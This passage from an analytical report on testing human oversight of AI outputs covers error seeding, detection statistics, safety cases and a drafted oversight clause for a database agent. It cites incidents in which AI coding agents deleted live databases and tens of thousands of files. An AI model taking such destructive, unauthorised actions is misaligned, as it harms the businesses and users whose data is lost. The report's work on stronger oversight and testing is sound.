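Omissions need particular care. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a lawyer can check a citation in an AI-drafted document but has to redo the research to find a controlling case the AI left out, because nothing in the document points to it. In a simulation summarized in epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions. The doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts without any edits, and 75 percent of the doctors considered the drafts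 safe. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the doctors caught only a quarter to a third of each type of error. They may have caught some omissions because they already knew what a good reply should contain, and a less expert overseer might catch none.

Knowing the outcome can also bias an audit. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) notes that when radiologists re-examine old mammograms, the share of cancers they classify as "missed" ranges from 10 to 35 percent, depending partly on whether they know about the later diagnosis. Auditors should therefore see only what the overseer saw at the time.

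Finally, the cases that matter most are those that both the machine and the human get wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes auditing clinicians and a language model on the same cases to see how often their errors overlap. When a model misses 10 percent of diagnoses and a clinician working alone misses 20 percent, both will miss 2 percent if their errors are independent, but up to 10 percent if the same cases are difficult for both. In mammography, lesions that are hard for radiologists also tend to be hard for AI. Testers who seed random mistakes instead of ones the machine makes could therefore overestimate *d*.

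### Sensitivity, bias and rare errors

Testers also need to separate an overseer's ability to recognize errors from her willingness to refuse cases. Signal detection theory does this, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems. The theory assumes that each case looks suspicious to the overseer to some degree. Errors look more suspicious on average, but some sound cases look more suspicious than some errors. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, measures her bias, which is how suspicious a case must look before she refuses it.

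If *H* is the share of errors she refuses, *F* is the share of sound cases she refuses, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Suppose one clerk refuses 90 percent of mistaken proposals and 30 percent of sound ones, and a second refuses 70 percent and 10 percent. The two are equally good at telling mistaken proposals from sound ones, with a sensitivity, *d*′, of about 1.8. (In medical trials, "sensitivity" means *H* alone.) They differ only in their criterion, which is −0.38 for the first clerk and 0.38 for the second. A manager could make the second clerk catch more mistakes by telling her to be more suspicious, but she would also refuse more sound proposals. To catch more mistakes and refuse fewer sound proposals, she would need better information, more time or more skill.

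When errors are rare, an overseer needs very high sensitivity to do more good than harm. If missing an error and overriding a correct output do equal harm, the earlier overseer, who caught 80 percent of errors, could override at most 0.72 in 1,000 correct outputs before doing more harm than good. Staying within that limit requires a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 4, more than twice that of either clerk.

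People also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

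Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3 percent to only about 1 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. Knowing they were in a study could also have affected the radiologists, but the researchers thought the radiologists would, if anything, have tried harder when the patients seemed real.

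People seem to miss rare targets mainly because their criterion for reporting one changes. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. They found no reliable change in sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. Small studies may have exaggerated the shift in criterion. Targets also appeared in 2 to 5 percent of images in most of the experiments, so they provide little direct evidence about checking a machine that errs once in 1,000 outputs.

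A test with many errors will therefore overstate the overseer's ability to catch them. If a machine errs once in 1,000 outputs and *s* is 0.9, a detection rate of 93 percent leaves a residual risk of 0.16 in 1,000. If the rate falls to 70 percent in ordinary work, as in Wolfe's experiment, the residual risk is 0.37 in 1,000, more than twice as high.

Seeding may also improve the performance it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among similar shapes. The students found more of the rare Ts when the researchers scattered extra ones through the task and pointed them out afterwards. False alarms stayed rare. Further experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making Ts seem more common, and that they helped little with targets that looked different.

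If this also happens at work, a bank that seeds errors for one month and then stops will overestimate how well its clerks do for the rest of the year. The bank should keep seeding every kind of error it worries about. The benefit isn't certain, however. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Interfaces that let people correct their responses may reduce some misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people who seldom see a target often respond too hastily, and that they can recover many of these misses if they can correct their responses. A bank could give its clerks a few seconds to cancel an approval before it takes effect. But Becker and colleagues note that simply making people wait before they respond has not eliminated the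 problem.

### How many trials a claim needs

Seeding errors sparingly makes a test more realistic but much longer. If testers seed an error in 1 percent of cases, they need 50,000 cases to include 500 errors. They can divide the cases among many overseers, but the group average may then hide one person who misses nearly every error.

A perfect test score can still leave considerable doubt about an overseer's true miss rate. If an overseer misses errors with probability *p*, the chance of missing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. After 30 trials without a miss, the true miss rate could still be about 10 percent, and after 300 it could be about 1 percent.

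The bank clerk who refused 46 of 50 mistaken proposals exceeded the bank's 90 percent requirement, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 81 to 98 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that she refuses at least 90 percent of mistaken proposals, she would have to refuse at least 462 of 500. The bank could instead use a smaller test and accept a greater risk of passing a clerk who isn't good enough, as long as it decides this before seeing her results.

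Testing the residual risk directly usually takes far more cases. To show that it is no higher than 0.28 in 1,000, a company would need about 10,700 decisions in a row without harm. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the best-known calculation of this kind for cars in *Driving to safety*. They calculated that, because American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

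One death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Waymo's much larger driverless fleet has so far driven about 270 million miles.

But test miles are rarely the only evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, argues that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions that already give some confidence in it. The more realistic question is how much confidence the driving adds. Suppose reviewers see a 10 percent chance that a system does harm once in 1,000 cases, and a 90 percent chance that it does practically none. After 1,000 harmless cases, they should lower the 10 percent to about 4 percent. Reviewers who started at 50 percent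 should lower it only to about 27 percent. The same test can therefore satisfy some reviewers and not others, so reviewers need to explain why they had confidence in the system beforehand.

### Safety cases, near misses and updates

A company can present that explanation alongside the test results in a safety case, the structured argument that the new UN driving regulation requires. A safety case for oversight might start from the claim that a payment agent and its approver together let through no more than three wrong payments in 10,000. Smaller claims about *e*, *d*, *s* and *f* would support this one, each with its evidence and assumptions. The claim about *d* might rest on 500 seeded errors and on the assumption that they resemble the agent's real mistakes. A critic can challenge a particular step, for example by showing that the test included no omissions. Because the company usually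 writes its own safety case and chooses the evidence, someone independent should look for what it left out.

Once people start using a system, records of incidents and near misses can show whether the argument still holds. A count of caught errors is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on both *e* and *d*. Suppose overseers caught eight errors per 10,000 cases in January and four in June. If they still catch 80 percent of seeded errors, the machine's error rate has fallen from 10 to 5 in 10,000. If they now catch only 40 percent, the machine's error rate is still 10 in 10,000, and with *s* at 0.9 the residual risk has risen from 2.8 to 6.4 in 10,000.

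Auditors can also estimate how many errors nobody has found. Suppose an overseer caught 42 errors in a month. Auditors re-examine the same cases without seeing her decisions and find 30 errors, 21 of which she had caught. This suggests she catches about 70 percent of errors, so there were probably about 60 in all. Together, she and the auditors found 51 different errors, which leaves about nine that everyone missed. If they tend to miss the same difficult errors, the true number is higher.

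An update can undermine this evidence even when it makes the machine more accurate. If a new version halves the error rate from 10 to 5 in 10,000, but its errors are subtler and the detection rate falls from 80 to 30 percent, the residual risk rises from 2.8 to about 3.7 in 10,000. A safety case should therefore list in advance the changes that trigger new tests. These might include a new version of the model, a different kind of case, a redesigned screen, a heavier workload than the one tested, many new staff, a serious incident, or a drop in the share of seeded errors that overseers catch.

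Not every change requires a full retest. After a model update, testers could run the model on a stored set of cases to estimate *e* and check for new kinds of mistake. If they find any, they need to measure *d* again with seeded errors of those kinds. A heavier workload affects *d* and *s* but usually not *e*. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* warns that repeating an audit after every change will be hardest where suppliers update their products often. If a supplier updates its model every week and a test takes a month, the evidence will always be out of date. A hospital could then insist on keeping one version for longer, or return to closer review until it has tested the new one.

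### Reasons that don't concern error rates

Many people have reasons other than accuracy for wanting a human to make certain decisions. A defendant might object to a machine setting her prison sentence even if it made fewer mistakes than judges. She may want to face somebody who can understand what she did, listen to her and explain the decision. Opponents of autonomous weapons often make a similar argument about dignity. They hold that a machine can't appreciate what it means to end a human life, so letting it choose whom to kill treats people as objects, however rarely it picks the wrong target.

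If this is why a law requires human judgment, low residual risk can't show compliance. The appropriate comparison may also change. Vaccaro and colleagues recognize that comparing a human-AI team with people alone makes sense where law or ethics rules out full automation, even if the AI alone would be more accurate.

The strongest reply is that the people harmed by additional mistakes have dignity too. Suppose a machine would wrongly refuse asylum to 10 applicants in every 10,000 and a human panel would wrongly refuse 30. Choosing the panel would mean wrongly refusing 20 more people. Some people would accept these extra errors so that every applicant gets a hearing. But hardly anyone would accept extra deaths to keep a pilot in control when a system could stop the aircraft from hitting the ground. Appeals to dignity are therefore more persuasive when the task is to judge a person than when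 it is to steer a machine.

Supporters of human judgment still need evidence, but of a different kind. If officials are supposed to consider each applicant as an individual, an inspector could ask them to explain a sample of their decisions from the file, without seeing the machine's output. If applicants are supposed to get a hearing, the inspector could count how many appeals reach a person who can change the result, and how often that person changes it.

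Holding an overseer responsible requires evidence of what they are able to do, which a name on an approval form doesn't provide. If well-trained, attentive approvers notice only 10 percent of errors planted as a test in the time they have, it would be unfair to blame one of them for missing a real error, and responsibility should fall on whoever set the time limit.

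## A worked example: writing and testing one oversight clause

Suppose a company uses a software agent to maintain its databases. The agent deletes old records, corrects addresses and tries out new layouts on test copies. The company's contract with the supplier has one sentence on oversight: "The agent shall operate under appropriate human judgment." This example and its figures are invented.

If the agent deleted the customer list, the company would struggle to prove a breach, because the supplier could argue that the administrator had exercised enough judgment by switching the agent on that morning.

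### Why nobody can approve everything

The simplest rewrite is "A person shall approve every change." An inspector could check that, but the agent makes 2,000 changes a day. At 30 seconds each, the approvals would take nearly 17 hours, more than two people could manage in a normal working day.

The company could hire a third person, but the benefit would be small for the money. Only 40 of the 2,000 daily changes delete live data, meaning data the business is using. If one deletion in 200 is wrong, the approvers see a wrong one about every five working days, among 10,000 prompts. Thirty seconds may also be too short to find out whether anyone still needs the data.

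Tired approvers look for shortcuts, such as approving all future changes of one type. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns that these blanket approvals "effectively remove human oversight from an entire class of operations".

### Sorting the changes

The company first has to name the decision and the harm. The decision is whether a proposed change should go ahead or stand. A deletion is harmful if someone still needed the data, and an edit is harmful if it makes a record false. Two senior administrators settle arguable cases without knowing what the overseer decided.

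The changes then need sorting by how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA Singapore, 2026) describes how the automation software company Dayos sorted IT requests this way, scoring each type on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits some of them every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's fix for another 30 percent. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

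The database company could sort its 2,000 daily changes in a similar way, and add a tolerated rate of harm for each group:

| Type of change | Number a day | Tolerated share wrong | The human's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting live data | 40 | 1 in 10,000 | Approve each deletion beforehand |
| Editing live data, with a way to undo it | 360 | 1 in 1,000 | Check each edit afterwards |
| Editing test data, with a way to undo it | 1,600 | 1 in 50 | Check a sample afterwards |

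Changes have to be grouped by what they do, whatever the agent calls them. Replacing a customer's address with a blank deletes the address, even if the agent calls it an edit. An edit that triggers an invoice may be impossible to undo once the customer has paid, so it also belongs with the deletions.

The group also can't depend on where the agent believes it is working. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

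### Finding the intervention window

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database report *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details didn't match, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups stored with the database, and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

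A design choice left too little time for anyone to review that deletion while it was happening. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent had found an old access token and sent its command directly to Railway's servers, where deletion was immediate, as Abdelwahab explained on the company's blog. Railway recovered the data. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that direct commands now have the same 48-hour delay.

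The database company can copy this, but 48 hours isn't quite enough. If the agent deletes something at six on a Friday evening, the window closes on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. Two full working days would cover weekends and public holidays.

Being able to stop the agent halfway would help much less. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate, a user who noticed after ten seconds would already have lost nearly 5,000.

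### From a tolerated rate to a pass mark

The company makes about 10,000 deletions in a working year, so tolerating one wrong deletion in 10,000 means accepting about one a year. With an error rate of 1 in 200, the agent will propose about 50 wrong ones a year, so the overseers must stop 49 of the 50, or 98 percent.

That is a lot to ask of one person, since the airport screeners caught 88 percent of planted threats. The delay gives the company a second chance to catch a mistake. An administrator could approve each deletion beforehand, and the data's owner, such as the head of sales, could get a notice afterwards and ask for the data back. If the administrator stops 90 percent of wrong deletions and the owner recovers 80 percent of the rest, together they prevent or reverse 98 percent. This assumes the owner is no more likely to miss the mistakes the administrator missed than any others.

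To test the arrangement, the company plants wrong deletions among sound ones. If the overseers stopped all 149 planted deletions, that would show with 95 percent confidence that they stop at least 98 percent of wrong deletions, because overseers who stop exactly 98 percent would have just under a 5 percent chance of stopping all 149 (0.98¹⁴⁹).

A team that only just meets the standard will nearly always fail this test. A team that stops 99 percent of errors would pass only about 22 percent of the time. If the administrator and the owner each stopped 95 percent of the errors that reached them, together they would stop 99.75 percent and pass about 69 percent of the time. The company could raise that to about 88 percent, with the same confidence in the result, by planting 236 errors and allowing one miss.

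If the company mixes each planted error with 40 sound deletions, the administrators have to review about 6,100 proposals, which takes about 300 hours at three minutes each. Using fewer sound deletions would save time but would make errors more common than they are in real work, and so easier to catch.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a similar test in its guide to human oversight. In a "forced error" mode, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable insulin dose, to test whether the doctor notices. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error could lead to a real mistake in live use.

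The database company can follow that advice for its main test by using a copy of its databases. But it also needs to know whether overseers stay alert months later, so it could plant one wrong deletion request a week in their ordinary work. The software would recognize it and leave the data in place even if everyone approved the deletion. If that safeguard failed, the company would still have two working days to restore the data. AESIA's rule makes more sense for an insulin dose, which can't be taken back once it's given.

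### The same clause with less oversight

For edits to live data, the company tolerates 1 wrong edit in 1,000. The agent again gets 1 in 200 wrong, so the overseers must find and undo 80 percent of its mistakes. The company needs only 14 planted errors to show this with the same confidence, provided the overseers catch them all. The agent can edit immediately because the company keeps the old version for two working days. The company has decided to accept that a wrong price might stay on the website for a day.

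In the test environment, the agent's mistakes mostly waste an engineer's time, and the company tolerates mistakes in 1 in 50 edits. The agent already does better than that without help, so nobody has to approve or check each edit. The human's job is to make sure the error rate stays low.

An administrator could do this by checking 400 randomly chosen edits a month, which would take about ten minutes a day. If no more than three are wrong, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 1 in 50. An agent that makes one error in every 200 edits would pass about 86 percent of the time.

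This light treatment depends on the test environment being separate, which it wasn't at PocketOS. IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the system itself where possible, because an agent may "forget" an instruction in its prompt. It also advises organizations to attempt forbidden actions before launch. The company's engineers could log in with the agent's test credentials, try to change live data, and confirm that the attempt fails.

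The administrators' work now takes a little over five hours a day: two hours for deletions, three for live edits and ten minutes for the sample. Approving everything would have taken nearly 17 hours, with less time for each deletion.

### The finished clause

In plain words, the clause might read:

1. Data is live if the company's register lists it as live, whatever the agent believes. Emptying a record counts as deleting it, and so does any edit to live data that the company can't undo.
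2. The agent has no means of deleting a backup, a whole database or more than 1,000 records at once.
3. An administrator must approve each deletion of live data before it happens. The screen shows what the data is, who last used it and who asked for the deletion, from records that the agent can't change. Each approval covers one deletion. No administrator reviews more than 20 an hour. If nobody answers, the data stays.
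4. The data's owner gets a notice of every deletion immediately, and the company can restore the data for two full working days.
5. The agent may edit live data without asking. An administrator checks every edit by the end of the next working day, and the company can undo it for two full working days.
6. The agent may edit test data without asking. An administrator checks 400 random edits a month. If more than three are wrong, rule 5 applies to test data until a later sample passes.
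7. Before the agent starts work, an outside tester plants 149 wrong deletions and 14 wrong edits among ordinary ones, on a copy of the databases. The overseers must stop or undo all of them in time, and must let through at least 95 percent of the sound deletions.
8. After launch, the tester plants one harmless wrong deletion a week.
9. The overseers take the full test again if the agent gets a new model or new tools, if it starts work on a new kind of database, if deletions rise by a quarter, if half the administrators change, if the overseers miss two planted deletions in a year, or if three real ones get through in a year.
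10. If the overseers fail, the agent loses permission to make that kind of change. They may retake the test only with new errors, and only after the company has fixed something that could explain the failure.

Rule 9 allows for bad luck. If the true rate were exactly the tolerated 1 in 10,000, at least one wrong deletion would get through in 63 percent of years, but three or more in only 8 percent. A single loss should therefore lead to an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the oversight has failed. Two misses among 50 weekly plants are more informative, because a team that had slipped to stopping 90 percent would miss at least two about 97 percent of the time.

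Rule 10 prevents the company from repeating the test until it passes by chance. A team that stops exactly 98 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing a single attempt, but a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

### What published templates ask for

The closest published equivalent is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document for public bodies that buy AI. Its oversight clause mostly repeats Article 14 of the EU AI Act, including "commensurate" and "as appropriate and proportionate". It requires the supplier to test the system against thresholds set beforehand and to reassess it after a substantial modification, but it sets no threshold for how many errors the overseers must catch.

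An optional sentence refers to further oversight measures in an annex, where a public buyer could put a clause like the one above. Most database agents are probably not high-risk under the act, and the European Commission also offers a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk on its *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells complains that the 2025 update was minor and that the official commentary does little to explain how to put the clauses into practice.

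*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until late 2027, when the act's high-risk duties begin to apply, only a contract can settle whether a human fallback is real. It also cites a trial in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors that 40 clinicians made with AI assistance. A contract that copied Article 14 would tell those clinicians to be aware of automation bias but would not require anyone to measure whether they were.

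Other templates help organizations think through their oversight. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns each part of Article 14 into questions, such as whether more than one person oversees each case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* has a form for recording who oversees a system, what they monitor, and when they intervene. When its researchers filled in the form for a hiring system, they found that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. The database clause has the same weakness, because an administrator may approve a doubtful deletion, assuming the owner will object. The tester should therefore record which of them stopped each planted error.

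Auditors' methods mostly check that a human has the means to intervene. LatticeFlow's *Human Approval for High-Risk Actions* calculates the share of high-risk actions that have an approval step. The operator decides which actions count as high-risk, and if the evaluation flags any others, they don't affect the score. An operator could therefore list one action, add an approval step to it and score 100 percent.

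AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, has a control on flagging risky outputs for human review. The copy on myctrl.tools, *Flag high risk outputs*, lists the control as optional, with a check every 12 months and documents such as a written policy as typical evidence. HITRUST, which certifies information security, tells assessors to confirm, using samples where possible, that operators can evaluate a model's outputs and intervene. This is closer to testing the system in use, but an operator who can intervene may still not notice when they should.

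AESIA's forced errors and IMDA's auditing advice come closest to measuring the overseers themselves. IMDA suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, since few overrides or very quick responses may signal rubber-stamping. Neither IMDA's advice nor AESIA's guide sets a pass mark for these measures, so a company could run AESIA's test, find that its staff missed half the forced errors, and still have followed the guide.

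### Attacking the clause

The company chose to tolerate one wrong deletion a year, but its customers would lose the records. The Commission's model clauses have a similar problem, because they let the supplier judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The company could at least publish the figure and compare it with its past error rate. If its administrators used to delete the wrong data once in 5,000 times, 1 in 10,000 would be an improvement. But no test can prove that one loss a year is acceptable, and a hospital's patient records should have a stricter limit than a list of old marketing contacts.

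The agent's error rate is also only an estimate. Suppose experts examined 4,000 of its proposed deletions and found 20 wrong ones. That is a rate of 1 in 200, but the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 130. At that rate, the overseers would have to stop 98.7 percent of wrong deletions to stay within the limit, and a test would need 229 planted errors to show that they do. If the company has no better evidence than this, a test with 149 planted errors is too small.

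Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, as many of the airport images were. The tester should start with the 20 real mistakes and add known accidents, such as a test job that deletes live data. Audits of ordinary work would then show whether the planted errors were realistic. If overseers catch every planted error but only 15 of 20 real ones, the test is too easy. Testers can't plant kinds of mistakes they haven't thought of, so the limit of 1,000 records and the two-day delay are there partly to reduce the damage from mistakes nobody predicted.

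The clause works least well if the agent becomes much more accurate. If one deletion in 2,000 were wrong, the overseers would need to stop only 80 percent of wrong deletions, but they would see a real mistake only about once in 50 working days. That would make it harder to stay alert, though the weekly planted errors should help.

If the agent improved to one wrong deletion in 10,000, it would meet the limit without the administrators. They could then refuse up to 500 sound deletions a year, within the clause's 5 percent allowance, to catch about one wrong one. But proving this error rate would take about 30,000 deletions in a row without a mistake, or three years' work, and the supplier would surely update the model before then. Replaying stored cases would speed this up, but the company would probably still keep people approving deletions for longer than necessary. That seems reasonable,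 since it can't recover the data after two days.

Staff will look for the planted errors, but this does little harm if those errors resemble real ones and arrive unpredictably, because anyone looking for them will also find real mistakes. Staff who refuse every deletion will fail the 95 percent rule for sound deletions. Managers have more ways to cheat. They could put their best people on duty for the main test or lighten everyone's workload that month, so the outside tester should choose the test dates and take the names from the ordinary rota. A manager could still warn a colleague about a planted deletion, and the only good way to reduce that risk is to tell as few people as possible.
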